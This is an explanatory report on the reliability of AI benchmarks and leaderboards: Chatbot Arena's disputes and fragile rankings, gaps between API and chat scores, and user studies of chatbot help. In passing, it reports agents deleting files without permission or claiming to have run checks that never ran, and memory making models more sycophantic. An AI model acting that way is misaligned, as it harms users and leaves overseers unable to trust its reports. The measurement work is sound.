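| The testing policy was unstated | It had been public since 1 March 2024. Arena publishes scores only for models the public can use. |
| Open models account for only 8.8% | The right figure is 40.9%, because the critics had left out open-weight models such as Llama. |
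| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. |

Arena added that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also argued that any substantial gain in score must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

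The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight ones, and the two groups together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena is also right that the 112% applies to ArenaHard, where it is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Even if the two identical models' scores differed only by luck, a company that is free to publish the higher score still benefits, so pointing out that the margins of error overlap doesn't answer the objection.

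Arena has the better argument about the size of that benefit. If a model's score is 15 points too high after its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 typical votes will cut the error to about 7.5 points, and by 30,000 votes in total it will be about 1.5. Even 11 points can matter for a while, because the leader in November 2026 was only 7 points ahead of second place.

New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' tastes. If the 27 variants differ in how chatty they are, the winner will be the one that Arena's visitors enjoy most, and they will keep voting for it. Whether it is also the best model for other people depends on how closely their tastes match those of Arena's visitors. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that Arena's first public responses did not address this kind of cherry-picking, and asked for a note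 beside each leading model with the number of variants the company had tested and their scores. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

Arena has since adopted more modest changes. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which adjusts the scores for uneven exposure but doesn't give smaller companies more data. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes after release. Neither change reveals how the discarded variants scored.

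### How two votes can change first place

Even without private testing, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) at MIT and IBM searched a public set of 57,477 Arena votes for small groups whose removal would change the leader. They found that removing two votes was enough.

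Removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In both votes, the model that moved up had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing three votes changed the top five.

Because testing every combination of votes would take far too long, Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking from scratch. The recalculation ensures that every change they report is real, but the method can miss others.

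They did the same for other rankings and for sports results.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
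| MT-bench (human judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

So the top of a ranking can be fragile even when the whole ranking rests on a lot of data. But the researchers picked the votes that would do the most damage, and losing two at random would almost never matter. The basketball result suggests that other rankings have the same problem. When two competitors are practically tied, very little evidence separates them, and which one is first hardly matters to a user.

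Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, argues in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that if first place depends on two or three votes, people can't assume the winner will consistently do better in practice. Margins of error only partly solve this problem. In some of the rankings that Huang and colleagues tested, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for those margins, but lost that status when they removed a small share of the votes.

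MT-bench, the most stable ranking in the table, uses 80 carefully written questions with follow-ups, and experts judge the answers. Huang and colleagues think this design explains its stability. But the ranking also covers only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1, came from different companies. The researchers also found that rankings are more stable when scores are further apart, so a wider gap at the top may explain much of the difference in stability.

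They recommend asking voters how confident they are, having reviewers check votes and filtering out requests that don't separate good models from weaker ones. Filtering could make the ranking steadier but less representative of everyday use. Movie recommendations are one of their examples of a subjective topic that may not separate the best models, but people do ask chat assistants what to watch.

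### Arena's changes in 2026

The votes from ordinary chats that Arena added to its rankings in May 2026 came from an experiment. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of those chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It ignores the comparison if the visitor skips the vote, so each of these votes has a winner.

Besides the bias toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies, Arena found that visitors favored the answer on the left. It corrected for both much as it does for style.

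Correcting for the company bias makes sense in a ranking of models, because a model shouldn't gain points for happening to follow another model from the same company. But if the advantage comes from a smoother continuation of the chat, the correction removes from the score something that people who stay with one assistant enjoy.

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, ranks agents by signs of how well their work is going, including file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval, rather than by pairwise votes. Agents are systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, often using tools such as a command line. The data come from people using agents on Arena's site for work such as software engineering and financial analysis. Arena produces the ranking with a method called causal tracing, which treats each agent as a system of several components.

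Behavior needs interpretation, and Arena has already had to redefine two of its signals. Its steerability score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%, although most people would rather use the second model. Since 30 September, Arena has based the score on every turn it can judge, so a model also gets credit for being right the first time.

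The other signal, for command-line errors, had a similar flaw. It measured how quickly a model recovered from an error, so a model that never made one got no credit. It also counted some harmless events, such as a search with no results, as failures. On 12 October, Arena switched to counting failures per command and now uses an AI judge to identify them.

In October, Arena also published an Alignment Index based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. It tracks serious failures, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that never happened. A voter comparing two polished answers could easily miss either one.

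### What voters never see

More votes and better formulas can reduce the effects of luck, screen position, uneven exposure and, to some extent, formatting, but they can't supply information that voters didn't have.

Arena hides the names of the models so that a famous brand can't win on reputation. As a result, the score can't reflect how much people trust the company behind the model. Someone deciding whether to paste medical records into a chat has good reason to care about that.

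Voters also don't see what each answer costs, so they can mark one as slightly better but can't indicate that it isn't worth 20 times the price. The wait on Arena's site may differ from the wait in a company's own app. Both models in a battle start from the same conversation, so an assistant that would have remembered a nut allergy the user mentioned last month gets no credit for it.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena limited requests to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words of English, which rules out a long contract or a novel. Llama 4 did badly on long texts. In Fiction.live's story comprehension test, reported by The Decoder, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% on texts of 120,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while Maverick scored 28.1%. Meta's experimental version of Maverick had ranked one place below Gemini on Arena. Some of the gap may have come from the early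 setup problems that Al-Dahle described, but Arena's voters couldn't have discovered the gap with such short requests.

A more basic limit is that visitors vote after reading an answer and usually before acting on it. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary in Rome will vote long before finding out that a museum on it is closed. A flattering answer can win for the same reason. Arena's accuracy ranking should reflect some factual errors, but it can't show whether the itinerary worked in practice.

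One alternative is to look at which models people choose when the results matter to them. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between different companies' models. Its customers use the models for real work and pay for most of them, so their choices reflect both quality and cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model on OpenRouter in the month to late April 2025, but Willison noted that it ranked only 20th on Arena.

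Usage figures also have problems. Willison pointed out that one very large customer could distort the OpenRouter ranking by switching models. The figures count text processed, so a few programs that handle long documents can outweigh thousands of short chats. OpenRouter's customers also reach the models through an API, so their choices are weak evidence about the apps that most people use.

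## The same questions through the API, the chat window and users' own accounts

Benchmark scores from an API are useful to app users only if the app answers about as well. Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University have twice tested whether it does, each time with a different group of colleagues. They used accounts set up for the purpose in one test and the accounts of 800 ordinary users in the other.

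### Seven systems, nine benchmarks

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent each system 1,458 prompts, five times through the API and five times through the chat interface, and collected about 102,000 answers. Because chat interfaces are slow to test, they used shortened benchmarks, including a 96-question version of MMLU.

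The researchers wanted any gap to come from the chat platform and not from accidents of the experiment, so they took several precautions:

- Companies can update a model at any time, so the software sent each prompt to the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other.
- Earlier conversations can influence an answer, so the team turned memory off and started each run in a new browser profile.
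- Web search might supply the answer, so they switched off all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't switch off Gemini's search, so every Gemini prompt, on both routes, began with a request not to use it.
- Subscribers to different plans may get different treatment, so all accounts with one company had the same plan and used the same network.
- Chat windows add formatting and buttons, so the software reduced every answer to plain text before grading it. A researcher who reviewed 1,280 of the gradings agreed with 98.7% of them.

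This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the team tested a barer chat app than most people use, with memory and search turned off.

The table shows average scores across the seven systems, in percent.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | API | Chat interface | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer science exam questions | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Solve school math problems | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
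| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible continuation of a scene | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two options fits a blank | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 |
| BBQ | Answer without relying on stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall expert-level facts | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 |
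| AITA | Avoid siding with whoever is telling the story | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 |

Systems scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API than in their chat interfaces (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Every system did worse in its chat interface, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API scored higher in 52, the chat interface scored higher in seven, and four were tied.

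AITA accounts for well over a third of the total gap, and without it the average would be about 2.3 points. It is named after the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Each test item pairs a post whose author the forum judged not to be at fault with a version rewritten so that the author is at fault. A model fails if it sides with the author both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the chat interface, the largest gap in the study at 28.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash Fast had a gap of 19.0 points. The test measures only one kind of sycophancy, and a model that always blamed the author would get a perfect score.

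GPT 5.4 Thinking also fell 19.0 points on WinoGrande, from 94.0% to 75.0%. This estimate is imprecise because the gap varied a lot between runs. The standard error was 4.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five runs.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues also measured test-retest agreement, how often two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a system gets a question right in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, so its agreement on that question is 60%. Average agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat interface. Someone who asked every question twice would see the result change between right and wrong for about one question in 32 through the API and one in 19 in the chat interface. Lower accuracy in the chat interface probably explains some of the difference, since a system that is always right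 has 100% agreement.

### Which rankings carry over

A uniform drop of three points would hardly matter to someone choosing between assistants, because their ranking would stay the same. The Spearman correlation between the API and chat rankings on each benchmark, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.52.

The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where API scores ran from 14% to 63%. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where API scores ran from 93.0% to 96.4%, a difference of about three questions out of 96. This is restriction of range again, so an API score is a better guide to large differences between apps than to small ones. With so few questions, even the API ranking might not repeat exactly, and correlating two separate batches of API runs would show how stable it is.

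On BBQ, the ChatGPT model GPT 5.4 Thinking led GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but trailed it by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat interface. In a separate check with three accounts, GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 94% on two and 90.7% on the third, although the difference could be chance.

The same data suggest that people who choose the more capable ChatGPT model may gain less from it than they would expect from the API scores. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 3.7 points through the API but by only 0.8 in the chat interface. WinoGrande accounts for much of that difference, but without it the lead still shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.4.

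### Trying to rebuild the chat window

A message typed into a chat app passes through several layers on the way to the model and back. An API request skips some of them and lets the programmer control others.

| Layer | What it can change | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tone, length, caution, readiness to commit to an answer | Added publicly circulated versions to API requests |
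| Routing | Which version of a model answers | Kept plan and network the same, but could not see the rest |
| Settings | Randomness and the amount of reasoning | Varied them through the API |
| Tools | Facts and sources, for example from web search | Turned them off or asked the model not to search |
| Memory | How far details about the user shape the answer | Turned it off |
| Output processing | Formatting, and whether a filter alters the answer | Removed formatting, but could not see any filters |

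Outsiders could keep testing through the API if they could add these layers themselves, starting with the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page for developers, explains that Claude's apps put one at the start of every conversation and that updates to it don't apply to the API. For each current model, the company publishes one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

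Wang, Baumann and colleagues added public versions of system prompts to API requests for five of the seven systems. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the chat interface's 94.8%. System prompts may therefore explain most of the gap in consistency between the API and the chat interface.

They did not bring the API's accuracy much closer to the chat interface's. The paper reports that the average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The 45 individual gaps it lists average less, but they rose from 3.8 points to 4.2.

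For these five systems, the average signed difference between the API and the chat interface fell from 3.4 points in the API's favor before the change to about 0.5 points afterwards. The added prompts lowered scores by roughly the right amount overall, but on the wrong benchmarks. GPT 5.3 Instant dropped from 88.3% to 63.0% on HellaSwag, while its chat interface scored 91.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.2% to 88.0% on AITA, while its chat interface scored 68.1%.

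A system prompt can change scores as much as the chat interface does. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, as the researchers point out, so the real ones are still a plausible cause of the gap. But a tester who adds a circulated prompt to an API request can't assume that the result is closer to what users get.

Settings made less difference. The team tried several levels of randomness with four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, and accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the eight tests. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight tests, where accuracy changed by 2.2 points. They didn't run these tests on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest.

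In the paper's WinoGrande results, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning turned off completely, compared with 94.0% for the Thinking version. If ChatGPT skipped reasoning on these short questions, that would explain a little under half of the fall to 75.0%.

### Whether it was the same model

The biggest uncertainty is whether the API and the chat window used the same model. Companies don't usually reveal exactly which version answers in a chat window, so the researchers matched each one to the closest name in the API documentation. If the chat apps used smaller or older versions, some of the gap would come from differences between models. Users would still get the worse answer, but the remedy would be different, because a company could fix that part of the problem by saying which version it had tested.

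OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.3 Chat* identifies the model as the version of GPT-5.3 Instant currently used in ChatGPT, but the model's average gap was still 2.4 points.

The team also tested only one plan per company: ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro. Free users might see a larger gap, a smaller one or none. The results barely changed with the time of day, or when the researchers asked two systems each BBQ question in a separate chat.

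They also ran BBQ from three accounts per company to check whether companies treat accounts differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 84% on all three, but 93% in the main experiment. This nine-point difference between two measurements of the same product is much larger than the average gap between API and chat.

The paper claims that switching from the API to the chat interface can hurt performance as much as going back a model version, but its comparison shows only that the two changes can move scores by similar amounts. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower on average in the chat interface. The paper compares this with a difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off, both through the API. But the 4.5 is the average size of the change on each benchmark, whether the score rose or fell. The newer model did much better on AITA and worse on the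 other eight benchmarks, so its overall score was 1.3 points lower than the older model's.

An independent study supports the general finding but contradicts one detail. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through ChatGPT without logging in, using 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. With web search off, ChatGPT scored 2.6 points lower than the API on SafetyBench and 2.8 points lower on BBQ, though the BBQ difference fell just short of statistical significance.

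Wang, Baumann and colleagues had found that the same model scored 2.5 points *higher* on BBQ in the chat interface. The two teams used different question samples and different kinds of account, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Subtracting a gap found in one of these studies from a published score would be unwise.

### Search and style

When Encarnación and colleagues turned on search, accuracy fell on both benchmarks, both through the API and in ChatGPT. On SafetyBench, it fell from 88.5% to 80.6% through the API but only from 85.9% to 84.4% in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT scored higher than the API when search was on.

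Search doesn't necessarily make assistants worse in general, because BBQ's questions are about people in short invented stories, and no website can reveal which of them did something. Search should help much more with questions about train times or last night's election. But the direction of the gap on SafetyBench depended on search, which is off in many benchmark runs and which users often leave on.

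The two routes also cited mostly different web pages, with only 4% appearing in both sets. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this difference is ordinary variation. With GPT-5.4, two answers to the same question through the same route shared only 17–18% of their cited pages on average, compared with 11% when one answer came from the API and the other from ChatGPT.

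Pu and colleagues at Duke University compared features of answers that multiple-choice scores don't measure. They took 50 health questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and asked each one three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words and the API's 268. ChatGPT used more headings and lists, and its language was slightly easier to read. It asked the user for more information in 76% of its answers, compared with 54% for the API.

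With GPT-5.4, several of these differences reversed. ChatGPT's answers were now harder to read than the API's, and 52% of them asked for more information, compared with 77% of the API's. A correction based on the older model would have made the estimate for the newer one worse.

The medical content differed much less. With GPT-5.3, the conditions, tests and treatments added in an API answer and a ChatGPT answer overlapped by 61.5%, compared with 65.3% for two answers obtained the same way. An API test may therefore give a fair idea of the medical topics ChatGPT will raise, but a poor idea of how the conversation will feel. These comparisons all used single questions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) extends the comparison to 20-turn conversations.

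### Eight hundred people's own accounts

All these researchers avoided memory, one of the main differences between an app and an API for daily users. ChatGPT stores notes about its users, and Gemini can draw on their search history. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) set out to find out what happens when real people ask the questions from their own accounts.

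The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant logged in, pasted 13 prompts into new chats and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers compared these with answers to the same prompts through the API, which gave the model no information about the person asking. They used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both small models that are now long out of date.

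Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, haircuts or college majors. When asked "What are some companies I might like?" through the API, the models named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% of the time, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. Answers from personal accounts were more varied for all nine prompts, on each of three measures.

Memory is an obvious explanation, but the study can't isolate its effect. The chat apps also had system prompts, which the API requests lacked, and may have had other information such as the user's location. A better test would have the same people ask the same questions with memory on and off.

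The survey may have increased personalization because the researchers told participants to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions if they wanted to use them, according to the preprint of *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025). Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they were reluctant to log in and others because the chatbot was slow. The researchers also examined 50 links to the original chats. Of the 32 usable links, four contained earlier conversation, so not everyone had opened a new chat each time.

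The other four prompts came from benchmarks, two from MMLU and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgment. On one of the MMLU questions, the model gave all four possible answers across users' accounts, a wider spread than through the API. But the researchers had chosen questions whose answers varied even through the API, because questions that a model always gets right would have been uninformative. The result shows that the spread can widen, but gives very little indication of how much a full MMLU score would change.

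### Simulated users

Asking 800 people to paste in hundreds of exam questions would have cost too much, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated some users. In the History version, they put a stranger's real conversation before each question. In the Profile version, they added a short description of an invented person. In a third version, they searched for old conversations related to the question.

Profiles produced the most varied recommendations, often more varied than those from real accounts. This may be because each profile joined a random description, such as one of a village mayor working on public health, to five random sentences, which might be about a retired person with eight grandchildren. Few real memory files contain such an unusual mix of details. Profiles can make a model's answers vary, but it is harder to match the variation that real users get.

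The team then ran 514 MMLU questions for ten simulated users of each kind. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was wider than for ten ordinary API runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower for simulated users than in any ordinary API run. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on HELM Lite, a public ranking that includes this set of questions.

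From this they conclude that personalization could completely reorder a ranking. That would require it to affect some models more than others. If a user's history lowers one model's score from 81% to 79% and another's from 80% to 78%, their order stays the same. The experiment covered two models and did not test whether the leading models would respond differently to the same user.

The researchers also counted the questions on which a simulated user got an answer that had not appeared in ten API runs. With the History version, this happened on 23% of questions for GPT-4o mini and 25% for Gemini. Part of this is chance, since a second batch of ten API runs would also produce some new answers. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a few API runs show everything a model might tell people.

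### When an answer should change

One of the MMLU questions in the field study asks how blood pressure in a capillary in the neck compares with that in one in the knee. The answer is the same for everybody, so any variation between accounts is a fault. But someone who asks "What are some companies I might like?" wants an answer about their own tastes, so a model that recommends Tesla to 93% of people is probably not much help, even though it is very consistent.

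However, variety doesn't prove that the suggestions suited anyone. The survey asked whether the recommended restaurants existed nearby but not whether people liked the recommendations. A model could also vary its suggestions for bad reasons, such as a stereotype about the user. To find out whether the variation helped, researchers would have to ask the users.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that memory can bring answers closer to what a user wants, but that models also apply stored preferences where they don't belong, which the researchers call irrational personalization. Their method checks whether memories are relevant before using them, and it fixed 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant. This suggests that much of the problem comes from using memories indiscriminately, which developers can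 change without giving up memory.

The more serious problem is that a model with information about a user may agree with them too readily. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from those chats. A memory profile based on a student's chats increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so memory doesn't always have this effect.

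*PersistBench* (2026) found that removing stored memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models it tested, although a failure rate of about 30% remained. The AI judge could see the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement with the user's beliefs as flattery.

These results make the AITA gap more worrying because Wang, Baumann and colleagues found it with memory turned off. For some models, regular users could get worse flattery than either the API or the bare chat interface suggests.

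Memory can also cause factual errors. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that assistants often give answers that fit what a user said earlier rather than the facts. A benchmark could catch these errors if testers supplied a suitable history. Changes in reasoning are harder to catch. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models details such as a user's age, occupation or disability before asking questions with no single right answer. The reasoning changed noticeably even when the final answers remained fluent and plausible, so a test that graded only the answers might miss the change.

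Outside researchers can do only part of this work, because automated tests of chat windows are slow and may break the companies' terms of use, and real memory files are private. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to provide anonymized or realistic synthetic profiles for testing. Pu and colleagues argue that, at least for health, regulators should require companies to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product.

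## When people, not test scripts, put the question

Even if OpenAI gave researchers an API that behaved exactly like ChatGPT, the researchers would still be writing the questions. A benchmark question is complete and clearly worded, and the grader scores the model's answer as written. Real users forget details, ask about something slightly different, misread the reply or decide that they know better.

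*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much results change when people put MMLU questions to a chatbot themselves. In one question, participants must pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. A model given all four options only has to work out that 559 rounds to 600. If a participant types "which number doesn't round to 500?" and leaves out the options, the model could return almost any number.

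### MMLU questions as conversations

Chang and colleagues chose 396 questions from five MMLU subjects and recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific. Each participant answered a few questions alone and then nine with the help of an unnamed chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller Meta model. Some had to try each of the nine questions on their own before opening the chat, while others could go straight to it.

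Participants earned $5 plus ten cents per correct answer. They couldn't paste the question into the chat, so they had to retype it or put it in their own words. The team collected 7,336 conversations across two pilot studies and the main study, but the accuracy figures come only from the main study.

The researchers also gave each model every question 50 times without a person involved, in two ways. In the letter-only test, close to the usual MMLU procedure, the model had to reply with A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, it could answer in any form, and GPT-4o then picked out the final answer.

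The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for people who used the chatbot without first trying the question themselves. Making people try it first changed none of these figures by more than six percentage points.

| Model and subject | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary math | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
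| GPT-4o, high school math | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college math | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary math | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| Llama, high school math | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama, college math | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

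GPT-4o helped people a great deal with math and physics, but they still did clearly worse than the model did when it had the full question and could answer in free text. A conventional MMLU score, which comes from letter-only answers, can also make a model look less useful than it is. GPT-4o scored 49% on high school math in the letter-only test, while people using it scored 70%, probably because the model couldn't work through the problem before answering. On average, the letter-only score differed from what people achieved with the model by 21 points, and the free-text score differed by 10.

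The gap between the two models shrank when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on free text, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only nine points, or five if they had tried the questions first. Some of this was luck, because the participants who got Llama scored 58% on their own, averaged over the five subjects, compared with 55% for those who got GPT-4o. GPT-4o added about 20 points to what people scored alone and Llama added about eight, so the choice of model mattered a bit more than the nine-point gap suggests.

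A model's score on a question was also a weak predictor of how well people answered it with the model's help (the correlation was about 0.45). If people had matched the model's accuracy, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with the small number of answers per question.

### Why the combined score differs

Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmarks, in which the person asks roughly the original question, the model answers it, and the person submits that answer. GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the figure is approximate.

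Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model had answered it correctly all 50 times on its own. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. In the other 64%, it gave either no clear answer (43%) or a wrong one (21%). Across all the conversations, 69% of people's first messages did not closely restate the question, often because they left out something essential.

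People also caught some of the models' mistakes. They caught Llama's more often than GPT-4o's, which helps explain why Llama, the weaker model, lost less accuracy when people used it. When people answered alone first, a model's help led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. A group that gets 55 questions out of 100 right alone would therefore gain about 24 correct answers and lose five or six.

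The study banned pasting, which makes it less like homework, where a student can often copy the whole question into the chat. For that student, the free-text score is probably the better estimate, as Chang and colleagues point out. Their experiment is closer to what happens when someone has to put their own question into words.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK to test how well chatbots help people who describe symptoms to them.

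Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

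The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that can search the web) or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

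The team also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often each model named at least one relevant condition when given the full text and when talking to a participant.

| Model | Condition named, full scenario | Condition named, chat with a person | Right level of care, full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
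| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, whichever model they had used. The control group, which had no chatbot, did so 47.0% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Both groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time.

VentureBeat also reported that the control group was 76% more likely to identify a relevant condition. That figure is the increase in odds, which exaggerates the difference in probability. The control group succeeded in 47% of cases and chatbot users in about a third, so the control group was roughly 40% more likely to succeed, which is still a bad result for the chatbots.

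Exam scores predicted this poorly. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases they scored above 80% on questions about a condition while people given the matching scenario had a success rate below 20%.

The scoring may have widened the gap between models alone and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when they answered alone, they had more chances to be right. This can't explain why people with chatbots did worse than the control group, because the same rule applied to both.

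### From the first message to the final answer

When given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases. In conversation with a participant, it named one in about 66, and the participant's final answer included one in no more than 34. So about 29 correct answers were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 31 more because the participant didn't pass it on.

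VentureBeat describes one of the conversations, in which the participant's scenario was about gallstones. In the first message, the participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, sometimes caused vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway meal. That message left out where in the abdomen the pain was and how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the final answer.

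The participant had those details in the scenario and left them out, but people without medical training can't be expected to know which details matter, and doctors ask for them. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 opened with incomplete information. In seven of the 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reproduces messages from two participants whose scenario described bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other that the cause might be a migraine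 or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark room. GPT-4o could have avoided the mistake by asking how the headache began.

Other mistakes came from the models alone. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK. Two models made a correct suggestion at first, then added wrong ones as the person supplied more details.

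Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Replacing the people with a model

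Studies like these take a lot of people and money, so both teams tried using a model to play the user. These simulated users had to hold a conversation and then make a decision, whereas the simulated profiles that other researchers used to study memory only had to supply background information.

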